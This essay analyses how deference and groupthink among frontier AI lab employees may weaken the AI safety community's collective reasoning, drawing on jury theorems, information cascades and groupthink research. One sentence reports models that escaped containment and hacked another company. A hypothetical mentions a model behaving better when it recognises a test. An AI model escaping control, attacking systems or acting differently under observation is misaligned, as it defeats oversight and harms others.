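# Groupthink among AI lab insiders and its effect on how the AI safety community reasons about risk

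## What does it mean to say that insiders' groupthink damages the community's reasoning?

A *frontier lab* is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The *AI safety community* consists of the researchers, funders, policy staff and forum writers, inside and outside labs, who work on catastrophic risk from AI. Lab employees hold much of the evidence about how dangerous the models are, and the community relies heavily on what they say. Some in the community worry that these employees adopt their leaders' beliefs or keep their own doubts private, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

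The clearest published statement of this worry is a comment Buck Shlegeris made on the forum LessWrong in late 2025. He wrote that many Anthropic staff trust what the company's leaders tell them "to an extent that degrades their understanding of AI-risk-relevant questions". Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation outside the labs, and has worked there on empirical alignment (experiments on whether AI systems do what their developers intend) since mid-2021, according to his Redwood Research staff profile. His claim about Anthropic staff is his own judgement, not the result of a survey or count.

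His sentence is about what individual employees understand. The larger claim, that the whole community reasons worse as a result, is about *collective epistemics*, meaning how well a group gathers evidence, shares it and reaches accurate beliefs. A hospital ward where nurses tell the surgeon what they noticed overnight has better collective epistemics than one with equally skilled nurses who say nothing. So even if employees are credulous, it takes further argument to show that the community is misled.

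### Who the insiders are, and why outsiders lean on them

Here, an *insider* is a current employee of a frontier lab with access to information that outsiders lack. For example, an engineer who reads a model's test results weeks before its release is an insider. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who quit publicly in September 2026 and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", stopped being an insider when he left, though he kept the knowledge he had gained there.

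Insiders do not all see the same things or think alike, so talking about "what the labs think" hides their disagreements. A safety researcher, a lawyer and a salesperson at one company may know almost nothing about each other's work. More than two dozen sources told the news site Axios that researchers and executives disagree over whether development of the most advanced models should continue, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*.

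Insiders share access that outsiders lack. They can use a model before the public can, including versions that the company never releases. They see the experiments that failed and the ones nobody wrote up, and they know how strictly the company applies its own safety rules when a launch date is close. They may also hear of accidents first. OpenAI itself disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) recounts. Outsiders depend on the company or someone who works there for inside information about such an event.

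Careers and money also connect the two sides. In *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith announced his move from Open Philanthropy, a main funder of AI safety work, to Anthropic. One commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking shares in the company, arguing that someone whose job is to evaluate Claude, Anthropic's model, should ideally not stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation suggests that further training is unsafe. Because of moves like Carlsmith's, many outsiders have a former colleague inside a lab whom they have good reason to trust, but who now has a financial interest in how the lab's risks are judged. Outside researchers who hope for a job at a lab, or for early access to a model, also have a reason not to press the lab too hard.

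### Deferring in private and deferring in public

Deference can be private or public. *Private deference* means adopting another person's belief without checking the reasons for it. A new employee defers privately if she believes the company's security is strong because the chief executive said so at a staff meeting. *Public deference* means voicing the group's or leader's position, or staying silent, whatever one believes. The same employee would be deferring publicly if she came to doubt the security but still nodded along when a journalist praised it.

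The table sorts employees by what they believe and by what people outside the lab hear from them. The lab's position might be that its next model is safe to release.

| | In public: agrees, or says nothing | In public: disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **In private: agrees** | Sincere agreement. The employee may have checked the evidence, or may have taken a leader's word for it. | Insincere criticism. The employee thinks the model is safe but runs it down to please sceptical friends. |
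| **In private: disagrees** | Hidden doubt. The employee thinks the release is a mistake and keeps quiet or defends it. | Open dissent. The employee objects under their own name, often on the way out. |

Outsiders cannot tell an insider's sincere agreement from hidden doubt. An employee who says "the model is safe" may have studied the test results, may have trusted someone else to study them, or may not believe the claim at all. Even when the employee is sincere, the statement should count for much more if they studied the results themselves. Outsiders also cannot tell insincere criticism from open dissent, but they probably misread criticism less often, because criticising an employer usually has negative consequences for the employee.

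Some AI lab insiders do have doubts that they haven't shared with the public. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, by Isaac and Conger, reports that after Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat viewed by The New York Times, "It's what we've all been saying." This is one person's remark, so it doesn't establish how many colleagues fully shared Coxon's view, but it does show that at least some staff had been voicing such fears to each other.

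"Public" here means visible to outsiders, because a lab's employees can argue freely among themselves but say little outside the company. Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasarala, described on a podcast how employees dispute the chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's internal messaging system. After one staff meeting, an employee who disliked a remark of Amodei's posted a complaint in Amodei's own channel and started a large debate, as Gupta relates in *‘Argue with Dario’*. Avasarala was praising his employer, so his account should be discounted somewhat. But even if it is entirely accurate, outsiders who never see the channel learn nothing from the debate.

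Deferring to a leader in public does different damage from deferring in private. An employee who defers only in public still has her own judgement, which may surface later through a resignation, a leak or a talk with a friend. If she defers in private too, she has no separate judgement to reveal, and she will sincerely repeat the leader's view even if she is promised anonymity.

Shlegeris's comment is about private deference, while the group chat is evidence of public deference, so neither confirms the other. If anything, they conflict slightly, because people who had been telling each other what Coxon later told the world had not accepted every reassurance from their superiors. Both descriptions could still fit different employees, or one employee on different questions. She might fear the pace of the whole industry but completely trust her own company's intentions.

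### Ways in which agreement can mislead

*Groupthink* is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive group's drive for agreement overrides its realistic appraisal of alternatives. For example, a board of old friends might approve a merger in an hour because nobody wants to spoil the mood. *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an NDTV opinion column, applies the word to Anthropic's seven founders, who control 50.1% of the voting rights. Former employees told the columnist that it was difficult to contradict the house view on existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future) when talking with other staff, though unnamed sources in an opinion piece are weak evidence. As the column describes it, the house view combines a belief that catastrophe is approaching with a belief that Anthropic has a special role in averting it.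 Conformity to that view could lead staff to exaggerate both the danger and the company's virtue.

Janis used "groupthink" to mean agreement that arises because members of a close-knit group want harmony. In everyday talk the word covers nearly any suspicious agreement, but several other processes produce the same outward unanimity without a close-knit group or a wish for harmony.

In an *information cascade*, people copy earlier choices in sequence, so their own evidence stops reaching the group, even though each person may be acting sensibly. For example, a visitor to an unfamiliar town skips the empty restaurant her guidebook recommends and joins the queue at a busy one, and the next visitor sees a longer queue.

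*Correlated errors* are mistakes that many people share because they rely on the same source or face the same pressure. For example, three colleagues might all miss a train because they read the same out-of-date timetable. Press coverage of the labs can also contain correlated errors. Isaac and Conger wrote their story for The New York Times, and The Irish Times published a version of it. A reader who saw both articles might think that two newspapers had independently confirmed the group chat, but both articles relied on the same reporting, so any error in it would appear twice.

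Silence also distorts the community's reasoning. The economist Timur Kuran used *preference falsification* for misstating one's private view in public because of social pressure, as when a guest praises a bad dinner in front of the cook. It is the active form of public deference. When enough people do it, the result can be *pluralistic ignorance*, in which many people privately doubt a position and each wrongly thinks the others accept it. Students who have not followed a lecture often stay quiet when asked for questions, each taking the silence as proof that everyone else understood. The Anthropic chat doesn't fit pluralistic ignorance well, at least among the people in it, since they evidently knew of each other's doubts, though outsiders did not.

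People in an organisation sometimes agree because of who joins, whom the organisation hires and who stays, even though nobody has changed or hidden a belief. This is a *selection effect*. Someone who thinks that building frontier models is indefensible will rarely apply to a frontier lab, so a lab's staff could all reject that view on their first day at work.

Two more terms help in judging how much this matters. An *independent impression* is what a person would believe from their own evidence and reasoning, before adjusting for what others think, like a juror's view of the case before the jury starts to talk. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a smoke alarm sounds in 90 of 100 fires and on 3 of 100 nights without one, its ringing has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of fire. An alarm that rang every night would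 have a ratio of 1, so its ringing would be no evidence of fire. Likewise, if employees would call their company's model safe whether or not it was, their saying so would be no evidence that it is safe.

### From deference to bad decisions

Groupthink could damage the community's reasoning first by reducing the number of *independent judgements*. Suppose a lab's head of safety concludes that a new model is fit for release and tells twenty colleagues. Two of them have studied the test results and reach the same view, while the other eighteen accept it on trust. Twenty-one people now hold the view, but only three have examined the question.

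Groupthink also leads to *unshared evidence*. One of the eighteen noticed last month that the model behaved better when it seemed to recognise a test. She assumes that the head of safety has allowed for this, so she doesn't mention it. The head of safety hears no objections and grows more confident. Deference therefore keeps facts as well as opinions out of the discussion, and the leader ends up knowing less than the staff do collectively.

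Outsiders then see a *false consensus*. A funder who asks around hears twenty-one people say yes and cannot tell that eighteen of them are repeating someone else's view. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), the forum writer TsviBT describes the same confusion. A listener who hears "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X" can examine Yudkowsky's argument, but one who hears only "I think X" from many people concludes that everyone thinks X and has nobody in particular to argue with. TsviBT suspects that the community's apparent agreement that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) will arrive within a decade is partly a false consensus of this kind.

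The last kind of damage is *worse decisions by those who trusted the consensus*. The funder cancels a grant for outside testing of the model, a legislative adviser drops a clause, and a graduate takes a job she would otherwise have refused. These people may have reasoned well from what they heard.

A real example of the whole sequence is harder to establish. TsviBT offers one from outside the labs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing drew many people into work on AI risk, favoured technical research, and TsviBT argues that those who followed him put too little effort into persuading the world not to build AGI at all. TsviBT calls this a "distributed correlated failure" caused by deference. This is one participant's reading of history, and it depends on the view that a campaign of persuasion would have been a better use of effort. In its favour, TsviBT admits to having deferred to Yudkowsky in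 choosing what to work on.

The chain can also break at any point. If the eighteen say openly that they are relying on the head of safety, the funder counts correctly and no false consensus forms. If the employee mentions the odd test behaviour, her trust in her boss does the group very little harm. And if the head of safety is right, the funder still makes a good decision, though for a weak reason.

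### When deferring costs more than it saves

Deference can still be reasonable, because nobody can personally check the safety of a vaccine, the effect of a tariff and the security of a data centre. TsviBT complains about deference but treats some of it as unavoidable. A company also needs people to carry out plans they would not have chosen. An engineer can do that and keep her own opinion of the plan, although in practice it is easy to go from working as if the plan is right to believing that it is.

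People disagree about how much deference is unavoidable. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, objected to TsviBT's example, arguing that people who meant to spend their careers on AI risk could have become experts in its main strategic questions. TsviBT answered that each of those questions could take a whole career, and that newcomers have to start somewhere. Dai's point seems stronger the longer someone has been in the field and the closer the question is to their own work. A new security engineer would have a good excuse for trusting the company's position on state legislation, but a senior alignment researcher would have little excuse for trusting its view of alignment.

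Deference also does little harm when mistakes show up quickly. A cook who follows a bad recipe finds out by dinner time. But an employee who wrongly trusts a leader's estimate of catastrophic risk may not discover the mistake for years, or may discover it too late to help. Deference does more harm still if the leader gains financially from one answer, or if the employee has evidence that the leader lacks.

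In a discussion of *ingroup deference* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that the choice between a probability adjusted for everyone else's opinion and an unadjusted one depends on its purpose, and rejected the idea that only the adjusted one is "right". Someone placing a private bet may want the adjusted figure. But an insider whose answer outsiders will combine with other insiders' answers does more good by giving her independent impression, because the adjusted figure already includes her colleagues' views and the outsiders would count them twice. Deferring saves her weeks of work, while most of the harm falls on people who never learn that she deferred.

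## How can sensible deference by each person make the group less accurate?

An engineer who defers to a better-informed colleague will usually be right more often than if she relied on her own guess. But when everyone in a group defers this way, the group can be right less often than if each person had relied on their own guess, because it loses the separate guesses whose errors could have cancelled out. Mathematicians and economists have worked out how large this loss can be, and laboratory experiments looking for it have had mixed results.

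### Why independent judgements are so powerful

The French mathematician Condorcet proved the basic result, now known as *Condorcet's jury theorem*, in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking the correct one. Suppose also that whether one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A few tosses may come out wrong, but most of a long run will almost certainly come out right.

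If three voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (all three are right with probability 0.343, and exactly two with probability 0.441). In a group of 11, the majority is right about 92% of the time, and in a group of 101, over 99.99% of the time. Individual voters are no more accurate in the larger groups, so the improvement comes entirely from different people making different mistakes.

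A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it doesn't guarantee that their judgments are independent. They can still make correlated errors if they have read the same report, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot courtroom.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for such common causes. In their version, adding voters still helps, but the group's accuracy levels off below certainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Roughly, even a huge group is right only as often as its members' shared evidence and circumstances point to the right answer. If an evaluation misleads most of its readers in one case out of ten, a thousand people who rely on it will reach the wrong verdict about that often, even if none of them defers to another.

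### How many opinions are there really?

A *correlation* measures how strongly two people's answers tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if they always match. Statisticians use it to estimate how many independent opinions a group of partly dependent opinions equals.

The calculation starts from how much the group's average answer would vary by chance. If each opinion has variance v (a measure of how widely it scatters), the average of n independent opinions has variance v/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is larger, at v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets this equal to the variance of a smaller, fully independent group and solves for that group's size:

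effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 people and a correlation r of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about ten. Adding more people after that barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation between each pair | 21 people count as | 100 people count as | 1,000 people count as | Ceiling for any number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
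| 0 | 21 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 17.5 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this idea to a panel of nine AI models, from seven model families, that graded other models' answers. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was about as informative as two independent judges, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best single member.

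*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) considers voters who each copy an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judge for themselves. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two voters is the square of that probability, so a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to copying about 32% of the time. At that correlation, a thousand voters count as only about ten independent ones, even though each thinks for themselves about two times out of three.

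The effective number measures how steady the group's average is, but it can be a misleading guide to how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* illustrates this with a group whose members all follow one common source on some questions and judge independently on the rest. Suppose that 1,001 people, each right 70% of the time, follow the common source on one question in ten. Their correlation is 0.1, so their effective number is about ten. When they follow the source, the majority is right 70% of the time, because the source is. On the other nine questions the majority is practically always right. Overall, it is right about 97% of the time, much better than a majority of nine or eleven independent voters would manage.

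Suppose the same people each copy a leader 32% of the time, independently of one another and on every question. The correlation is again 0.1, but the group is far less accurate. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if she thinks for herself (68%) and gets the answer right (70%), which happens about 48% of the time. The majority is therefore usually wrong when the leader is, and the 1,001 people together are right only about 73% of the time overall.

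If voters are each right 70% of the time, a large group can overrule a mistaken leader only when its members copy the leader less than about 29% of the time. When they copy 25% of the time, a majority of 1,001 people is right about 98% of the time. When they copy 35% of the time, the majority is right about 70% of the time, which is no better than the leader alone. A small rise in deference inside a large lab could therefore do a lot of harm or almost none, depending on how much people already deferred. Nobody has measured how often people at any lab defer in this way.

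Correlation also makes it much more likely that everyone is wrong at once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels with 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases. When the hidden scores that determined who was right had a correlation of 0.2, all 14 were wrong about once in 2,000 cases, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 67. The correlated panels also disagreed less. At least two advisers took each side in about 95% of cases when the advisers were independent, but in only 63% when the correlation was 0.5.

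### How a cascade forms

The copying in these examples is mechanical. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that perfectly rational people can also seriously harm the group by copying each other.

In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something. One choice is correct, and at the start each is equally likely to be the right one. Each person gets a private clue, called a signal, that points to the correct choice with a fixed probability, here 70%. They see what everyone before them chose, but not the clues behind those choices. Someone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. Suppose adopting is correct.

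1. Ann goes first and has only her own signal, so she follows it. She adopts with probability 70%, and everyone can work out what her signal was.
2. Bob sees Ann's choice. If his signal agrees with it, he makes the same choice. If his signal disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Ann and Bob both adopt with probability 59.5%, both reject with probability 19.5%, and split with probability 21%.
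3. Carol comes third. If Ann and Bob both adopted, she knows that Ann's signal favoured adopting and that Bob's probably did too. Even if her own signal favours rejecting, adopting is still correct with probability 57%. She adopts whatever her signal was.
4. Dan sees three people adopt, but he knows that Carol would have adopted anyway, so her choice adds nothing to what he could learn from Ann and Bob. He is in the same position as Carol and does the same. So does everyone after him.

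If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out, so Carol is in the position Ann was in and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is about 0.04%.

Every pair that doesn't split starts a cascade, so the chance of ending in the correct one is 59.5% divided by 79%, or about 75%. In the other 25% of sequences, everybody ends up making the wrong choice permanently. If 101 people voted on their own signals instead, the majority would be wrong about once in 75,000 votes. People receive the same signals in both cases, but in the cascade nearly all of those signals stay private.

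Each person still does at least as well as she would alone. Ann and Bob are each right 70% of the time, Carol 74%, and people far down the line 75%. If Carol followed her own signal for the good of the group, she would lose about four percentage points of accuracy, while the benefit would go to people who came after her. Economists call this kind of effect on other people an externality. Urging people to reason more carefully won't solve the problem, because Carol is already reasoning correctly about her own choice.

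The loss depends on people seeing only what others chose. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of research, compares this with a group whose members can also see each other's evidence. Such a group keeps accumulating evidence and almost certainly settles on the right answer. Under the 70% assumption, seeing only other people's choices gives less than a fifth of the improvement that seeing their evidence would.

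A slightly better-informed leader can make the group less accurate. Suppose that Ann's signal is right 71% of the time and everybody else's 70%. Bob no longer tosses a coin when their signals disagree. He copies Ann, and so does everyone else. The whole group is now right 71% of the time, down from 75%, even though Ann is better informed and nobody is worse informed. Some institutions guard against this by having junior members speak first. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that some courts in the US Navy still do something similar. A company does the opposite when its chief executive announces a view at a staff meeting before the discussion.

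Cascades are also fragile. Carol's choice rests on little more than two people's evidence, however many others have since joined. If somebody published an opposing signal as reliable as Carol's, the next person with a contrary signal would act on their own signal, breaking the cascade. Agreement maintained by punishing dissenters is usually much more robust, because new evidence doesn't remove the punishment. If a lab's staff agreed only because they were copying each other, a single well-publicised contrary result could change many minds within days.

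Real offices differ from the model in ways that could weaken a cascade. Dan can ask Ann for her reasons, and people can say how confident they are. If someone goes from 80% to 74% confident that a system is safe after seeing a worrying test result, her colleagues learn something about that result that they wouldn't if she had just said "safe" both times. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that if people's choices respond even slightly to their private evidence, others can keep learning from them and no cascade forms. An engineer who overrates her own evidence may be wrong more often than her colleagues and still improve the company's overall judgement, because she keeps acting on that evidence when a better-calibrated colleague would copy others.

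### What happens with real people

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the cascade model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, the other with two dark and one light. A die throw decided which urn was used. Six students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce a guess about the urn, and they earned money for a correct guess. A guess based on a single draw would be right two-thirds of the time. In the main version, the earlier guesses should have outweighed a student's own draw in 56 rounds, and a cascade formed in 41 of them. Some students followed the earlier guesses to the wrong answer, as the model predicts.

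The urn task isolates learning from others, because one answer is objectively correct and a student gains nothing by pleasing the group. Neill, a theorist who distinguishes information cascades from those driven by reputation, treats the task as a clear case of an information cascade. Both kinds could occur in an AI lab's office, and the experiment can't show how much each would contribute.

Later evidence suggests that people copy less than the model implies. Georg Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pooled 13 experiments of this type. When following others would have paid off better, participants usually stuck with their own signal. On average, they abandoned it only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. This reluctance cost them money but left more information for later participants. It is unclear whether lab employees would be as reluctant, since they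 know their leaders are well informed, while the participants were watching strangers with no better evidence than their own.

Cascade experiments force people to choose between two answers, but Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked for numerical estimates in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them about facts such as the number of new immigrants to the city and the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. Each student estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, some saw none of the others' estimates, some saw the group's average, and some saw every individual estimate.

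In a Zurich experiment, students who saw other people's answers moved towards them, so the range of estimates narrowed. The students became more confident as they converged, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. The narrower range also left the truth nearer its edge or outside it, which can mislead someone who consults the group. Suppose ten advisers give estimates between 5% and 60% for some risk, and the truth is 50%. Their client knows that 50% is possible. If the advisers talk and converge on 10% to 20%, the client will probably rule it out.

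In a published reply, the psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out that the students' individual estimates became more accurate on average when they could see other people's, even though the group's estimate did not. Something similar happens to Carol and Dan. Someone who wanted to be right about Swiss immigration would have done well to look at the other answers, but a researcher who wanted the best group average would have done at least as well by keeping them hidden.

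Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reached a more favourable conclusion in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online for estimation tasks, such as judging the calories in a photographed plate of food. Most worked in networks of 40, where they guessed alone, then revised their guess twice after seeing the average guess of the people they were connected to. Some networks were decentralised, with the same number of connections for everyone, and others were centralised, with one person connected to everybody else. A control group revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

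In the decentralised networks, the group average became more accurate even as the individual guesses grew more alike. This happened because people whose first guess was good tended to revise it less than people whose first guess was poor, so the average moved towards the better guessers. In the centralised networks, the average moved towards the guess of the person in the middle. The group became more accurate when that guess lay in the direction of the truth and less accurate when it didn't.

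The Zurich groups had no central person either, so the shape of the network can't be the whole explanation for the different results. The Zurich study had only 12 groups of 12 people, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect. It also used harder questions, so the more accurate students may not have known they were more accurate. Becker and colleagues' explanation suggests that influence helps only when people with better answers hold firm. If the person who holds firm at a lab is the most senior one, the group will move towards that person's answer, and will improve only if that person knows more.

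These experiments are a useful check on the mathematics, but none resembles an argument about catastrophic risk. The participants were mostly strangers with nothing to fear from disagreeing, unlike members of a close team who discuss a question face to face. The questions also had known answers, so the experimenters could tell who was right.

### Can a community share too much?

So far the problem has been that people share conclusions without the evidence behind them. But the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that a community might do worse even when its members share all their evidence honestly. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated scientists choosing between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better and shares the results with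 the colleagues she is connected to, and everyone updates their beliefs correctly.

Suppose the new method is better but has an unlucky start. If every scientist hears about the early failures, all of them may return to the old method. Nobody then tests the new one, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. In a sparser network, only some of the scientists hear about the failures at first, and the others continue with the new method long enough for its real success rate to become clear. Zollman's sparsely connected communities were more often right than his densely connected ones, though they took longer to settle on an answer.

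Zollman later illustrated this *Zollman effect* with research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer's large study of stomach biopsies found no sign of bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. About three decades later, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea and showed that it was largely correct. If fewer researchers had heard of Palmer's result, or had believed it, some might have kept looking. The example fits the model well, but a single famous error can't show how often communities lose good ideas this way, or how often wide publicity helps researchers discard bad ones.

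Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran Zollman's model under a wider range of conditions to test how much the result depends on his choice of numbers (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Sparse communication helped only when the problem was especially hard, with few scientists, small experiments and little difference between the two methods. In easier conditions, well-connected communities were about as accurate as the sparse ones and reached their answer sooner. The three concluded that advising real communities to communicate less would be a mistake.

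Some questions about AI risk do look hard in the relevant sense, because there are few frontier labs and nobody can run a hundred trials of a catastrophe to see which safety method prevents it. That is a reason to fund several research approaches at once. Restricting what researchers tell each other is a much worse way to get the same variety, because it also slows warnings about dangerous model behaviour.

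### The case for deferring anyway

Deference makes a division of labour possible. A specialist who has spent a year on one question may be right about it 90% of the time, while colleagues who have thought about it for an afternoon are right 70% of the time. Matching her accuracy would take a majority vote of nine such colleagues, all judging independently. If they had all read the same two blog posts, even a hundred colleagues might fall short. The colleagues do better to trust the specialist and spend the year becoming specialists in something else.

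TsviBT accepts this argument in *Tools for deferring gracefully*, the sequel to *The problem of graceful deference*, a forum post about deferring to Yudkowsky. TsviBT maintains that serious doubt takes a lot of effort and that deferring on most questions is not shameful, but objects to deferring while pretending not to. Someone who has adopted a colleague's view can say whose view it is, send critics to that colleague, and say what would make her stop trusting the colleague, such as a record of confident claims that turned out to be false.

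The recommendation most relevant to cascades is that people who adjust a probability in light of other people's opinions should also report the unadjusted one, their independent impression. Carol could say, "My own evidence points towards rejecting, but I'm adopting because Ann and Bob did." She still makes the choice that is best for her, and everyone after her learns what her signal was. If each person did the same, nobody would have to make a worse decision, and the 101st person would have 101 signals and be right over 99.99% of the time.

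In practice, Carol may not have an independent impression if she heard the chief executive's view before she looked at the evidence. Forming one afterwards takes time, and she has to try to ignore what she heard. If she knows nothing about a question, her impression may be close to worthless, and listeners who gave it the same weight as a specialist's would end up worse informed. She may also not want to admit how little of her stated view is her own.

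Separate impressions can still share a source, such as a safety evaluation that Ann, Bob and Carol have all read. If they follow TsviBT's advice to say where their information came from, a listener can count the evaluation once and ask whether anybody has checked it.

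## Does research on groups support the idea of groupthink?

In the cascade model, Carol copies Ann and Bob because copying gives her the best chance of being right. In Janis's theory of groupthink, people go along with the group because they want harmony. His theory is the best-known explanation of how clever people come to agree on a terrible plan, but researchers have confirmed only parts of it. They have much better evidence for a related failing, in which groups talk mostly about what everyone already knows.

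### What Janis proposed

Janis set out the theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised it in 1982. He compared four American decisions that ended in disaster with two that went well. The disasters were the failure to prepare Pearl Harbor for a Japanese attack in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. The successes were the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he came to consider his best example.

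From these cases he inferred that certain conditions make the members of a group seek agreement above all else. In his account, they then show recognisable symptoms and decide carelessly, and careless decisions tend to turn out badly. He thought the most important condition was cohesion, meaning that members like each other and value belonging. The others were isolation from outside opinion, a leader who pushes a favourite option, the lack of a methodical procedure, members with similar backgrounds and beliefs, high stress from an outside threat, and a temporary loss of confidence, for example after a recent failure.

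Janis listed eight symptoms:

1. Members feel invulnerable and take excessive risks.
2. They take the group's morality for granted.
3. They explain away warnings together.
4. They think of their opponents as wicked, weak or stupid.
5. They keep their own doubts to themselves.
6. They believe that everyone agrees, partly because nobody objects.
7. They put pressure on anyone who does object.
8. Some of them act as "mindguards", shielding the group from unwelcome information.

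Janis argued that a group affected by groupthink considers few options and doesn't examine its own aims. It seeks little expert advice and favours information that supports its plan. It overlooks the plan's risks, never reconsiders the options it rejected, and has no proper fallback.

At the Bay of Pigs, the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy and his advisers had approved the plan after weeks of meetings. Janis thought they felt invulnerable after Kennedy's election victory and underrated Castro's army. The advisers also assumed the exiles could escape to the mountains if the landing failed, although about 80 miles of swamp and jungle lay in the way. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected in private memos but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother,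 took Schlesinger aside and told him the president had made up his mind. Janis counted Schlesinger's silence as self-censorship and Robert Kennedy's intervention as mindguarding.

### How the theory has fared

Janis relied on case studies and apparently found experiments sterile and artificial, according to an article in *The Psychologist*. But he already knew which decisions had failed when he looked for symptoms of groupthink, and people who write memoirs after a disaster tend to remember the warnings. Other psychologists were slow to test his ideas, and fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink itself appeared between 1972 and 1998, according to *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter from Montgomery College. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the historical research and eleven laboratory studies.

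Laboratory studies found little evidence that cohesion, the condition Janis thought most important, leads to groupthink. Researchers tried to make some groups more cohesive by putting friends together, telling members that their personalities matched, or offering a prize to the best group. Two of the teams found that this had no effect. Contrary to Janis's prediction, Carrie Leana found that members of less cohesive groups held back more of what they knew. Brian Mullen and colleagues analyzed nine experiments and found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though they found hints of harm in large groups whose members liked each other personally.

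A few minutes of encouragement in a laboratory may not create the loyalty that grows over years in one organisation, so these results don't rule out an effect at a company. But when Philip Tetlock and colleagues used historians' accounts to rate ten decisions, including all of Janis's, they found only a weak link between cohesion and the drive for agreement.

The evidence about leaders is stronger. Esser found fairly consistent support for the claim that groups consider less when their leader pushes a favourite option. In Leana's experiment, groups had to decide in what order to lay off six employees. When the leader announced a preferred solution early, members discussed fewer alternatives and tended to accept the leader's. But in private, they agreed with their group's solution less than members of groups with more open leaders did. They were deferring in public, so an observer who saw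 only the group's decision would have overestimated how many people the leader had convinced.

Clark McCauley found the same split when he re-examined Janis's cases. He concluded that most of the groups had sincerely accepted the plan, but that some advisers had gone along with the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions without being convinced. McCauley also scored the cases on eight conditions of his own, close to Janis's. Pearl Harbor, supposedly a case of groupthink, met three, while the Marshall Plan met four and the careful decision to blockade Cuba in 1962 met five. The number of conditions met was therefore a poor predictor of groupthink, though isolation, a pushy leader and similarity among members predicted it better than the other conditions. Roderick Kramer, using records declassified since Janis wrote, argued in 1998 that Janis had overrated group dynamics at the Bay of Pigs and underrated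 Kennedy's political calculations.

Janis's eight symptoms are also hard to separate. When Esser analysed answers to a commercial questionnaire with a scale for each symptom, he found three broad factors instead of eight. Some of the scales were so unreliable that their questions barely measured the same thing. These results are a reason to be wary of using Janis's list to diagnose groupthink in a company. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counted 24 variables in the model and judged that researchers had still adequately tested only a few of them.

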